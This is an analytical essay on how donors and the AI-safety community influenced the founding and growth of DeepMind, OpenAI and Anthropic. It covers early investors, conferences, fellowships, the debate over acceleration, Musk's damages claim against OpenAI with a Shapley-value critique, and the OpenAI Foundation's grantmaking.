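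Spark's terms were closer to normal for venture capital. Anthropic announced that Razavi was joining its board in connection with the 2023 round. If the founders had raised money from ordinary investors from the start, they would probably have had at least one investor on the board two years earlier, and might have faced more pressure to release a product.

Anthropic went on to get similar or better terms from much larger investors, which weakens the case that the philanthropists' money protected its independence. Allocations cites court disclosures from early 2025 that Google owned about 14% of the company with no voting rights, board seat or board observer. The cloud companies gained in other ways. Amazon, for example, became Anthropic's main supplier of computing. A similar deal in 2022 might have tied Anthropic to one supplier when it had little bargaining power.

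Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his strategy was to "displace money that doesn't care". This works only if other investors would have funded the lab anyway. If a lab could raise $100 million from ordinary investors and Tallinn provides it instead, the lab grows at the same rate but has an owner who worries about safety. If ordinary investors would have provided only $40 million, his $100 million displaces $40 million and adds $60 million, and the lab grows faster. An investor who wants credit for displacing other money therefore has to argue that the lab could have raised it elsewhere, which implies that his investment did little to get the lab started.

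The argument is reasonable for DeepMind, where a venture capital fund owned more than a quarter of the shares and Google was willing to buy the whole company. It is weaker for Anthropic's first round, and it hardly applies to FTX's money, most of which had no other investment to displace. Shares can also be resold. The Abu Dhabi company that bought much of FTX's stake became an owner of Anthropic without having to show how much it cared about safety.

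Tallinn saw part of this problem at the time. He told Semafor he had had mixed feelings about Anthropic because he welcomed a lab focused on safety but saw creating another competitor as "proliferation". By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but wasn't sure that anyone should be doing such work.

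*Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tallinn has since gone further. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected human extinction within a few years if people failed to keep AI under control, and called for a halt to AI training. Moskovitz made a milder appeal when Anthropic went public, saying in the statement Jacobine quotes that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

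These statements may influence the public or the company's staff, but the investors have almost no power as shareholders to enforce them. Under the structure described in Anthropic's November 2026 filing, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so Tallinn and all the other shareholders together could not outvote it. An independent trust chooses the majority of the board.

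## Charitable money spent around the labs

Donors also paid for conferences, university research, training and career advice, none of which appears in a lab's accounts. This spending helped DeepMind meet its first large investor and later helped some researchers find jobs at labs. In 2025 one team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave more to bring people into work on AI risk and similar dangers than OpenAI's charity had received in donations since its launch. But the largest known sums came after the labs had found investors, and there is little evidence of how much those sums helped the labs grow.

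### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

Yudkowsky's charity, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran a conference called the Singularity Summit. The name refers to the idea that AI could start improving itself and quickly surpass human intelligence. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a talk there on using neuroscience to build AGI. According to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference.

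DeepMind went on to raise its first £2 million, of which £1.4 million (70%) came from Thiel, whom Hassabis had gone to the event to meet. That money was an investment, and the only charitable spending involved was the cost of the event.

The meeting could have happened without the conference, perhaps through a personal introduction. Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, according to The Spectator's *Sam Alton*, and Thiel was already a donor to Yudkowsky's institute. But Hassabis evidently thought the Summit was the best route.

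It is harder to judge whether DeepMind needed Thiel. According to *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis and DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few people believed in the idea. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. This suggests he was hard to replace in 2010 and much easier to replace two years later. Without the meeting, DeepMind might have started up to two years later, or on time with less money from Tallinn and others.

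Thiel, DeepMind's largest early backer, wasn't mainly worried about safety, so the common description of this as the AI safety movement funding a lab by accident is only partly right. Hodson reports that Thiel said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. The conference attracted people who feared powerful AI as well as people who, like Thiel, were impatient for it.

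### The 2015 conference and OpenAI

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of AI, held a conference in 2015 that Elon Musk attended. Musk gave the institute $10 million that year, separately from his gifts to OpenAI, which he co-founded in December.

A forum post, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, lists the conference among the ways the safety community indirectly supported labs. Its only evidence is that Musk attended and later helped start OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because Musk was already interested enough in AI to have invested in DeepMind. The post's author acknowledges that discussion of indirect support easily becomes "vague and speculative".

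There is better evidence that ideas influenced OpenAI's founders. According to The Spectator, Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman may have said this partly to provoke Yudkowsky, who thinks labs like OpenAI are likely to cause a catastrophe. But if the remark is even roughly true, essays and arguments did more than any event to create OpenAI. Donations to Yudkowsky's institute helped support that writing, for a tiny fraction of what it costs to run a lab.

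### Gifts to universities

The largest known gifts for AI outside the labs went to universities and other research institutes, mostly in the late 2010s, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for a college of computing | $350 million |
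| Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit he had founded | $125 million |
| Paul Allen | University of Washington, for a computing school | $40 million |
| Dwight Diercks, an executive at the chip company Nvidia | Milwaukee School of Engineering | $34 million |
| Reid Hoffman, Omidyar Network, and the Knight and Hewlett foundations | An AI ethics and governance programme run by centres at MIT and Harvard | $26 million |

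Universities received $450 million from these gifts, not counting the Allen Institute. That is more than three times what OpenAI received from 2016 to 2021. In 2015, Open Philanthropy also began funding research on AI's risks and potential, eventually granting tens of millions of dollars.

The $450 million should not be counted as a subsidy to labs. Schwarzman made his gift in 2018, so a student who began a four-year degree that autumn would have graduated in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The ethics programme did not train engineers. The remaining $74 million went to the other two computing schools, which also teach students who never work on AI.

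Older university research probably helped the labs more. Investors were wary of AI for much of its history, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes philanthropy and government as steady sources of money when they were. Universities still produced most new AI models in the mid-2010s. The labs hired people trained at universities and used the results that universities published. Hassabis did a PhD in neuroscience at University College London, where he also met Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder.

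But governments paid for much of this research, and there is no known estimate of how much of the labs' progress depended on the charitable part. Every lab can also use published research, so it may not have changed how the labs rank against each other. The Chronicle's claim that philanthropy played an "outsize role" also needs some caution, because the magazine is for people who work in philanthropy and a charitable foundation paid for the reporting.

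Donors helped labs more directly by funding EleutherAI, a non-profit research group with an annual budget of less than $3 million and grants from Open Philanthropy, Omidyar Network and others. Its leader, Stella Biderman, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired away employees at three or four times their previous pay. These companies gained researchers whose experience donors had helped pay for. The number of people hired must be small, however, and EleutherAI's founders came together only after OpenAI had released GPT-3.

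### Fellowships, career advice and job listings

Coefficient Giving's team for "capacity-building", which means increasing the number of people working on global catastrophic risks, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its recipients include:

- 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and lists jobs
- MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors
- university student groups

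Asya Bergal, who works on the team, argues for this spending in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). The spending is meant to produce people who reduce AI risks wherever they work, and some of them end up at labs.

In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers without showing them a list. About 60% named at least one organisation or programme that the team was funding. The most common answers were university groups (25%) and 80,000 Hours (20%).

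The survey is reasonable evidence that the programmes change careers, but poor evidence about lab growth. The respondents included lab employees, but the published results don't count them separately. People who attended a student group and then took an ordinary engineering job at a lab may never have received the survey. The funder also ran the survey itself and found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, so the percentages are probably too high, as Bergal partly acknowledges.

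Two researchers' careers show how the process can work. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours put him in touch with people working on AI safety and persuaded him to try the field before committing to it. He did three research placements, one at DeepMind, then joined Anthropic. Gabriel Wu went from a Harvard student group to a training course, a research organisation and finally OpenAI's alignment team.

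Nanda's story is stronger evidence than most that the labs gained someone, because he would otherwise have left the field. A programme that persuades someone to choose Anthropic over OpenAI adds nobody to the labs as a group. But Bergal chose these examples to illustrate success, so they are weak evidence of how often the programmes succeed.

Critics worry that such programmes also supply people for capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. In the discussion below Bergal's article, one commenter cited an analysis of former MATS participants in which 49% were working on alignment or on keeping AI under control and 1.4% on capabilities, a ratio of 35 to one. Another commenter, who called the participants "our alumni", gave a ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job. The two figures may cover different years or use different definitions. By either figure, most participants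 who take safety or capabilities jobs do the kind of work the donors intended.

The first commenter argued that even a much worse ratio would be acceptable. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 to each group, there would be seven capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, down from ten. The argument holds if the danger depends on the ratio between the two groups. But the programme would also have added 5% to the capabilities workforce, which anyone who mainly wants more time before powerful AI arrives would count as a loss.

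The labs also gained more than job titles suggest, because safety researchers can help build better products, as they did with ChatGPT.

### The dispute over how much the community sped up AI

Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace helped run the Lightcone Offices, a workspace near San Francisco for people concerned about AI and other catastrophic risks. The offices cost about $3 million to operate in 2022, according to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. Lightcone's main funders had been Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and FTX's charitable arm joined them that year. In 2023 Lightcone closed the offices, partly because Habryka had begun to doubt that the people they served were doing more good than harm.

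In *Shutting down the Lightcone offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), Habryka wrote that alignment ideas and the effective altruism and rationalist communities had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. (Rationalists, partly inspired by Yudkowsky's writing, try to improve human reasoning.) He thought the communities had probably made powerful AI arrive considerably sooner, and said he would feel better about a world without the three labs, though he was quite uncertain.

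One reader guessed that the community had brought AI forward by about five years on average. Another asked whether the effect could be more than a decade. Someone, probably Habryka, replied that the chance of that was 3%, reasoning that computing would have become cheap enough within a decade for somebody else to try the same methods. These people know the history well, but none of them gave a calculation. Their guesses also cover everything the community did, including its investments and its members' own research.

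A large role in founding the labs could have produced a speed-up of several years only if nobody else would have done the same work soon afterwards. The post *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* defends this premise by arguing that believers in AGI drove progress towards it, and that ordinary commercial incentives mattered much less. On this view, hardly any other organisation had a serious plan for building AGI.

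Facebook's opening of an AI lab in 2013 and Google's purchase of DeepMind a few weeks later count against that premise, since they show that large companies were willing to pay for AI research. But large companies were slower to pursue large language models, and the believers seem to have made a difference there.

*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives two examples. Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to build larger language models partly because he thought alignment research needed them. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, then moved to DeepMind, where he persuaded sceptical colleagues to take language models seriously and in 2020 helped start the organisation's first large one.

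Alignment researchers also developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that lacked this training. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations. The essay's author finds this hard to believe, partly because the larger model in OpenAI's comparison had already learned from good examples.

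This is the best evidence that people worried about AI sped it up, because it identifies advances and the people who made them. It is much weaker evidence that grants did, because the labs employed these researchers and paid for their experiments. Charitable spending outside the labs had little direct part in the work.

The economist Tyler Cowen accepted Habryka's account but took a more favourable view of it in *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He called the movements' influence "truly remarkable" and argued that safety funding and AI progress can't be separated, because without progress nobody would have a real interest in safety. Some donors were interested well before ChatGPT, since Tallinn became worried in 2009 and Open Philanthropy was making grants in 2015. But public interest grew enormously after ChatGPT, so Cowen's argument fits the wider public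 better than it fits donors.

### The defence of the spending

Bergal's article led to the same argument in 2026. One commenter wrote that, loosely speaking, capacity-building had produced all three labs, and that if the labs were counted, its overall effect so far was probably "strongly net negative". Bergal replied that anyone who blames this work for the labs must also credit it with the movement concerned about catastrophic risks. She doubted that the labs had arrived early enough for the world to lose much useful time. She thought that without the movement, the world would have faced the same dangers while less aware of them.

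Habryka made a similar point about counting harms and benefits equally broadly. He thought the value of the movement's long public record of concern might outweigh the harm from the acceleration, but still found it "pretty plausible" that the total effect was harmful. He objected most to programmes that send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI. By that test, a fellowship that leads to a job at a lab could be worse than one that helps people outside the labs understand the risks.

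Bergal's defence depends on the movement being hard to replace and the labs being fairly easy to replace. Some evidence supports the first claim. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and philanthropists provided its starting money. Other benefits are less certain. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a commenter doubted that the safety movement had made much difference to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because companies had commercial reasons to do it anyway. If commercial incentives would have produced both the labs and the safety research, the spending did less harm than its critics believe and less good than its defenders believe.

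Bergal's argument is stronger for current spending. AI now gets so much money from other sources that a programme sending a few dozen people to labs can hardly change the pace of development. That was much less true in 2010. The recent programmes can therefore be worthwhile even if the early support for labs was a mistake.

Other people defend the acceleration itself. Karnofsky, for example, argues that OpenAI was probably more careful than whatever company would have replaced it. This defense works only if the early labs were more cautious than their likely replacements and stayed cautious once they had competitors. *What just happened?* acknowledges that Anthropic held back its Claude model before ChatGPT came out. But OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so Anthropic's restraint delayed its own product, not the race. No one knows how careful the replacements would have been.

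Christiano offered a different reason to welcome early progress. He argued that if researchers hold back while computers keep improving, AI could later advance very suddenly when somebody uses all that computing power at once. Early progress would make later progress slower and give people more time to adapt. This argument assumes that early progress doesn't lead to much more computing power. The 2026 essay points out that it did, with five technology companies now spending more on buildings and equipment than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Early progress may still have made the change more gradual, but it probably also made AI advance faster later.

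### Separating the money from ideas and friendships

The community would have had much of its influence without grants. Legg had given talks warning about AGI before he helped found DeepMind. Tallinn had his own fortune to invest. Nanda came across the community at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which was free online.

For people who joined later, Bergal's survey allows a rough comparison between organised programmes, most of which need donors, and popular writing. Respondents mentioned university groups, 80,000 Hours and the effective altruism conferences 186 times, almost twice as often as the writings of Yudkowsky and five other popular authors (101 times). The programmes and the writing also work together, since readers may join student groups, which may hand out books.

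Money seems to have mattered most to individuals choosing careers. Hobbhahn said that a personal grant ended his worries about whether AI safety work was financially responsible. 80,000 Hours introduced Nanda to several people, some of whom he already knew but hadn't had the confidence to contact. In both cases, a fairly small amount of charitable spending led someone already interested in the work to take a job in it.

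The labs' founding depended much more on ideas, personal ties and the private wealth of a few people than on charitable spending around them. The Singularity Summit is the one known case in which a charitable event had a plausible, traceable effect on a lab's first funding. Even in that case, Thiel's investment and the founders' work account for most of any speed-up. If the community did bring AI forward by five years, the grants it made around the labs probably account for only a small part of that.

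## Assigning a share of OpenAI's value to its donors

For his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk hired the economist C. Paul Wazzan to estimate how much of the OpenAI charity's value came from Musk's early support. Musk had donated about $38 million, and Wazzan attributed 50% to 75% of the value to him, or $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion. This is the only known formal attempt to price early gifts to a frontier lab. The case ended before Wazzan could present the figures at trial. Even if they were right, they would be of little use in judging whether OpenAI had needed Musk's money, because Wazzan took OpenAI's success as given and estimated Musk's share of the credit.

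### What there was to divide

Until October 2025, the charity was entitled to any profits OpenAI's company made above the capped returns. Such a claim is very hard to price because it could end up worth trillions of dollars or nothing.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The company was valued at about $500 billion, so the foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, nearly 1,000 times the $133.2 million that donors gave from 2016 to 2021.

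The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, which a 26% shareholder could not normally do.

OpenAI settled these terms after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The 26% was therefore partly negotiated, so it doesn't measure what the charity had contributed. If the parties had agreed on 20%, the stake would have been worth $100 billion, and Wazzan's method would have credited Musk with about a quarter less for the same donations.

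### Wazzan's four factors

Wazzan works for a consulting firm, Berkeley Research Group, and is also a venture capitalist. He assumed that the court would find OpenAI liable, then estimated how much of its gain to attribute to Musk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists the four factors behind his range:

1. Musk's share of the money OpenAI received before he left in 2018
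2. the stake Musk would have held under an ownership table that the founders drew up in 2017 for a possible company
3. Musk's stake in his own AI company, xAI
4. Musk's non-monetary help to OpenAI

The 60% figure from Musk's lawyers probably came from the first factor, since his share of the gifts in 2016 and 2017 was roughly that. Wazzan argued that early donations mattered more to OpenAI's success than money that arrived once it was established. This is reasonable, and investors act on it when they demand more shares per dollar from a younger company. But it isn't a reason to stop counting gifts when Musk left. Asked when OpenAI had become established, Wazzan said it was "sort of a continuum", which would be a reason to give later gifts gradually less weight.

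The choice of period makes a large difference. A 60% share of a $130 billion stake is $78 billion, while 29%, Musk's share of all gifts up to 2021, is $38 billion.

The 2017 ownership table is evidence of what the founders thought Musk was worth to them, or at least of what they were prepared to discuss. But they were presumably counting the money and work they still expected from him as well as what he had already given. They never created the company it described, and Musk left the board a few months later.

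The xAI comparison has a similar weakness, because Musk founded xAI and still runs it. OpenAI's lawyers also complained in *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026) that Wazzan had cited Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest stake. Musk's side answered that an AI startup was a better comparison than a carmaker such as Tesla. It probably is, but the comparison still relies on a single company chosen by the plaintiff's expert.

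Wazzan considered the non-monetary help very valuable but gave it no separate figure. When OpenAI's lawyers asked how much of the 50% to 75% came from donations and how much from other help, he said, "I haven't parsed it out." He also acknowledged that people wouldn't find one of his steps in a textbook. Both statements come from his opponents' brief, which selected his weakest moments. Still, the judge's summary of his method doesn't suggest that he had a formula for combining the factors. Two economists could accept all four facts and reach different ranges, with no way to show which of them was wrong.

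### From a percentage to $109 billion

The table's dollar amounts for OpenAI and Microsoft come from BTW Media's *Judge questions Musk's $134bn OpenAI damages claim*. Dividing each amount by Wazzan's percentage gives the total he must have apportioned.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share attributed to Musk | 50% | 75% |
| Amount claimed from OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
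| Implied total for OpenAI | $131.0 billion | $145.9 billion |
| Amount claimed from Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Implied total for Microsoft | $26.6 billion | $33.4 billion |
| Amount claimed from both | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

Wazzan's low estimate for OpenAI fits a 26% stake in a $500 billion company almost exactly, but his high estimate requires the stake to be worth $14.9 billion more. If he had valued the stake at $131 billion in both, his high estimate would have been $98.3 billion. The other $11.2 billion comes from the higher valuation, not from a larger contribution by Musk.

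Neither the judge's order nor BTW Media explains the gap. Wazzan probably paired a low percentage with a low estimate of what he was dividing, and a high percentage with a high estimate, since the Microsoft figures show the same pattern. He may have left the warrant out of the low estimate and valued it at about $15 billion in the high one. He could also have used a higher price for the company, since 26% of $561 billion is also $145.9 billion, or added some of Microsoft's holdings. OpenAI and Microsoft objected that he had counted some of the money twice by assuming Microsoft's stake should flow back to the charity.

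News reports usually gave the claim as $134 billion, more than the charity's entire stake was worth in October 2025. The figure exceeds the stake only because it includes Microsoft's gains.

### The objections and the ruling

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Wazzan had treated Musk as if he owned part of the charity, which they considered legally impossible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge to weigh $135 billion damages theory in Musk lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's money was a gift, which is a good reason not to describe the $109 billion as profit on an investment.

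Musk asked for disgorgement, a remedy that takes away what a wrongdoer gained, regardless of what the victim lost. Under that theory, he didn't need to have owned anything, but he did need to prove that OpenAI had wronged him and profited from it. The choice of remedy accounts for nearly all of the claim's size. Repaying his $38 million with simple interest of 7% a year for nine years would cost about $62 million. The companies' lawyers pointed out that Musk wanted up to 2,900 times what he had put in.

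They also objected that nobody could replicate Wazzan's calculation, that he had never properly compared Musk's help with other people's, and that he had ignored causation. The last objection matters most for judging the role of philanthropy. Wazzan had not tried to work out whether the $130 billion stake would have existed without Musk.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also doubted his report. "Do I find it convincing? Not really, not particularly persuasive," she said at a hearing on 13 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026). But she indicated that she would allow it. PYMNTS's *Musk’s $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge* reports that she was unwilling to throw out the testimony over a five-page motion, and said that without it Musk would have no evidence of damages and the trial would be over.

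Her written order followed on 25 March. She wrote that she had to decide whether Wazzan's method was too unreliable to be heard, not whether she agreed with it. She found that he had explained why each factor was relevant and had drawn on financial literature and his own experience funding startups. The lack of an accepted method did not trouble her much, because valuing Silicon Valley startups is unusual work and the facts of the case were fairly new. She treated the cherry-picking complaint as an argument for giving the testimony less weight, which OpenAI could make later. She rejected the complaint that he had not compared Musk with other contributors, citing passages of his report.

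She wrote that damages experts may assume the plaintiff will prove liability and causation, often through other witnesses, and then calculate the damages that would follow. The rule makes sense in a courtroom, where different witnesses cover different parts of a case. Wazzan's percentages therefore aren't evidence that Musk's gifts caused OpenAI's success, because he assumed that someone else would prove causation.

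### A verdict on timing

Musk changed his demands before the trial. BTW Media reports that by 17 April he had said he would not seek money for himself and wanted any award to go to OpenAI's charity. This request fitted his complaint that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but it was hard to reconcile with Wazzan's calculation, which was largely based on shares that the charity already owned. The judge had significant reservations and required a formal waiver covering Musk, xAI and any fund he controlled if he kept to this position.

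She also separated the questions of liability and remedies. Wazzan's evidence concerned only remedies, so the jury never heard it. Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial and went ahead with the rest, including breach of a charitable trust.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to sue. Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* reports that the jury found he had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021, and that he did not file until 2024. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to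 dismiss the case on the spot.

The verdict form covered only the time limits, so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors, whether anyone had profited wrongfully, or what Musk's contributions were worth. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", as quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). That description is unfair because time limits exist for good reasons, but he was right that the court had not ruled on the substance.

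Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. No ruling on an appeal is known as of early December 2026. According to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, law professor Shubha Ghosh thought such findings were very rarely open to appeal because the rule is usually clear. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would still have to prove that OpenAI had wronged him before any court needed Wazzan's percentages.

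### Why a share of the credit is not a measure of need

Economists have a standard way to divide credit, though Wazzan did not use it. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed imagining that the contributors to a joint project arrive one at a time, and crediting each with the value added on arrival. Because the order of arrival is arbitrary, the Shapley value is the average over every possible order. For contributor *i* among *n* contributors:

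Shapley value of *i* = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of [value once *i* has joined − value just before *i* joined]

The shares always add up to the full value of the project. Contributors with identical roles receive equal shares, and a contributor who never adds any value receives nothing.

Suppose a group of founders needs money from one of two funders, A and B. Both are willing to pay, and either could pay the whole cost. The lab is worth 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. There are six possible orders:

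| Order of joining | Whose arrival lets the lab open |
|---|---|
| Founders, A, B | A |
| Founders, B, A | B |
| A, founders, B | Founders |
| A, B, founders | Founders |
| B, founders, A | Founders |
| B, A, founders | Founders |

The founders complete the project in four of the six orders, so their share is 2/3. A and B complete it once each, so each gets 1/6. If either funder had never existed, the other would have paid and the lab would have opened anyway, so each funder's counterfactual impact is zero even though each receives a sixth of the credit. For a project worth $130 billion, that sixth would be about $21.7 billion.

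Assigning both funders a share of zero would be odd too, because the founders would have had no lab if neither had given. Zero is the right answer for A when A is deciding whether to give and B is ready to give instead, but it is a poor way to divide thanks or profits afterwards.

A funder's Shapley share can also be smaller than its counterfactual impact. If the lab needs both funders, the lab and each funder get 1/3 of the value, but each funder's counterfactual impact is all of it. When either funder was enough, each had a Shapley share of 1/6 and no counterfactual impact.

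A rough version for OpenAI uses the gifts from 2016 and 2017, about $28 million from Musk and $19 million from everyone else. It treats the other donors as a single party, counts Musk only as a funder, and assumes that OpenAI needed some minimum amount to survive those two years and that nobody else could have replaced missing money.

| Minimum OpenAI needed | Other founders | Musk | Other donors | Outcome without Musk's gifts |
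|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $19 million | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Survives |
| $19 million to $28 million | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Closes |
| $28 million to $47 million | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Closes |

Musk's donations are the same in every row, but his share of the credit ranges from 17% to 50%. OpenAI spent about $40 million in those two years, which would put it in the bottom row if it had needed every dollar, though a smaller lab could have survived on less. Listing the other donors separately would also change everyone's share. The Shapley value therefore still requires judgement, but its advantage over Wazzan's method is that anyone can see and change the assumptions.

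It can also show what his range would require. Musk did more than give money, so suppose that OpenAI could not have succeeded without him. If the other founders, taken together, were equally indispensable and no other donor was needed, Musk's share is 50%, the bottom of the range. For Musk's share to reach 75% in a model of this kind, he must be indispensable while any one of three partners would have been enough. In general, someone who needs just one of *n* interchangeable partners gets *n*/(*n* + 1) of the credit, which is 3/4 with three partners.

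If the second case applied to OpenAI, the lab could have lost any two of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever and done just as well. That is hard to believe, and it conflicts with Musk's own argument that recruiting Sutskever was one of his most valuable contributions. Other assumptions could produce 75%, but they would have to make Musk much more important than everyone else combined. The bottom of Wazzan's range is arguable, if generous, but the top is very hard to defend.

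### What the stake has returned to charity

Musk and the other donors own none of the stake, whatever share of the credit they deserve. The OpenAI Foundation owns it, and held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Very little of that wealth has reached other charities so far.

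| When | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million | Grants made |
| 2025 | About $41 million | Grants to more than 200 organisations |
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Commitment with no time frame |
| March 2026 | $1 billion | Pledge to make grants over the following year |
| About April to December 2026 | $1 billion | Grants approved, with hundreds of millions of dollars paid |

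The rows overlap, so adding the amounts would count some money twice. The 2024 figure and the two promises come from *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty 2026). The last row comes from a Chinese-language news brief, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* ("OpenAI's non-profit foundation has $167 billion in assets, making it the largest US charity by assets"), which relayed other press reports.

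OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, announced the $25 billion commitment on the day of the restructuring. He said in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that it would go to health research and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce the risks of AI and increase its benefits. The commitment has no deadline, so it is hard to hold the foundation to it. OpenAI's history is also a reason for caution, because donors had paid about 13% of the $1 billion pledged at its launch by 2021.

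The foundation's grants in 2025 equalled about 0.025% of its year-end holdings. Most of that was probably the $40.5 million in grants to community groups that it announced in December. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), it announced another round, which gives $50 million to 163 US non-profits that provide local services, arts or journalism and want to explore AI. Because its wealth depends on an AI company, the foundation has an interest in more people using AI, but the recipients may choose any company's tools or none.

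The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from the American rule that most private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, because it still qualifies as a public charity, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. For a foundation with $167 billion, the rule would require more than $8 billion a year. The foundation also has practical reasons for starting slowly. It received its shares only in October 2025, it has had to hire people to choose grants, and shares in a private company are harder to sell than publicly traded ones. One of those hires, Jacob Trefethen, who now leads the foundation's grants for health and life sciences, came from Coefficient Giving, the funder that gave OpenAI $30 million under its old name.

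The public could also benefit from OpenAI's product, not only from the charity's grants. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies non-profits, told Beaty that whether the product serves humanity is as important as what happens to the money. That benefit, or harm, is much harder to measure than grants. If the reports of its payments in 2026 are right, the charity has already given away more than the $133.2 million it received from 2016 to 2021.

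## Would the labs have grown without the gifts?

Without gifts, OpenAI's founders would probably still have opened a lab, but as a company with investors. The gifts almost certainly determined OpenAI's legal form. Their effect on how fast it grew and how it ranked among labs is much less clear, because a company might have started more slowly but could have bought large amounts of computing power sooner.

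### The alternatives the founders discussed

Emails from Musk's lawsuit show that OpenAI's founders considered at least four other ways to set up or continue the lab. The forum post *OpenAI email archives* collects many of these emails.

| Alternative | When | Who would have paid | How soon | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab under Y Combinator | 2015 | Altman and other donors, perhaps including Musk | At once | Still a charity, but tied to Y Combinator |
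| A company with a parallel charity | November 2015 | Musk and other startup investors | Probably within months | Investors would own the lab |
| A for-profit company | Autumn 2017 | Mostly Musk | By about the end of 2017 | Musk would control it at first |
| Part of Tesla | Late 2017 to early 2018 | Tesla | Almost at once | Tesla's shareholders would own it |

Donors had already paid for almost two years of OpenAI's research when the for-profit and Tesla plans came up. Those plans help show what OpenAI could have done if the gifts had stopped, but they are weaker evidence about a lab that never received gifts.

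In May 2015 Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, and the researchers would get startup-like pay. A month later Altman suggested beginning with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. On 20 November, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, he was still planning a non-profit called YC AI.

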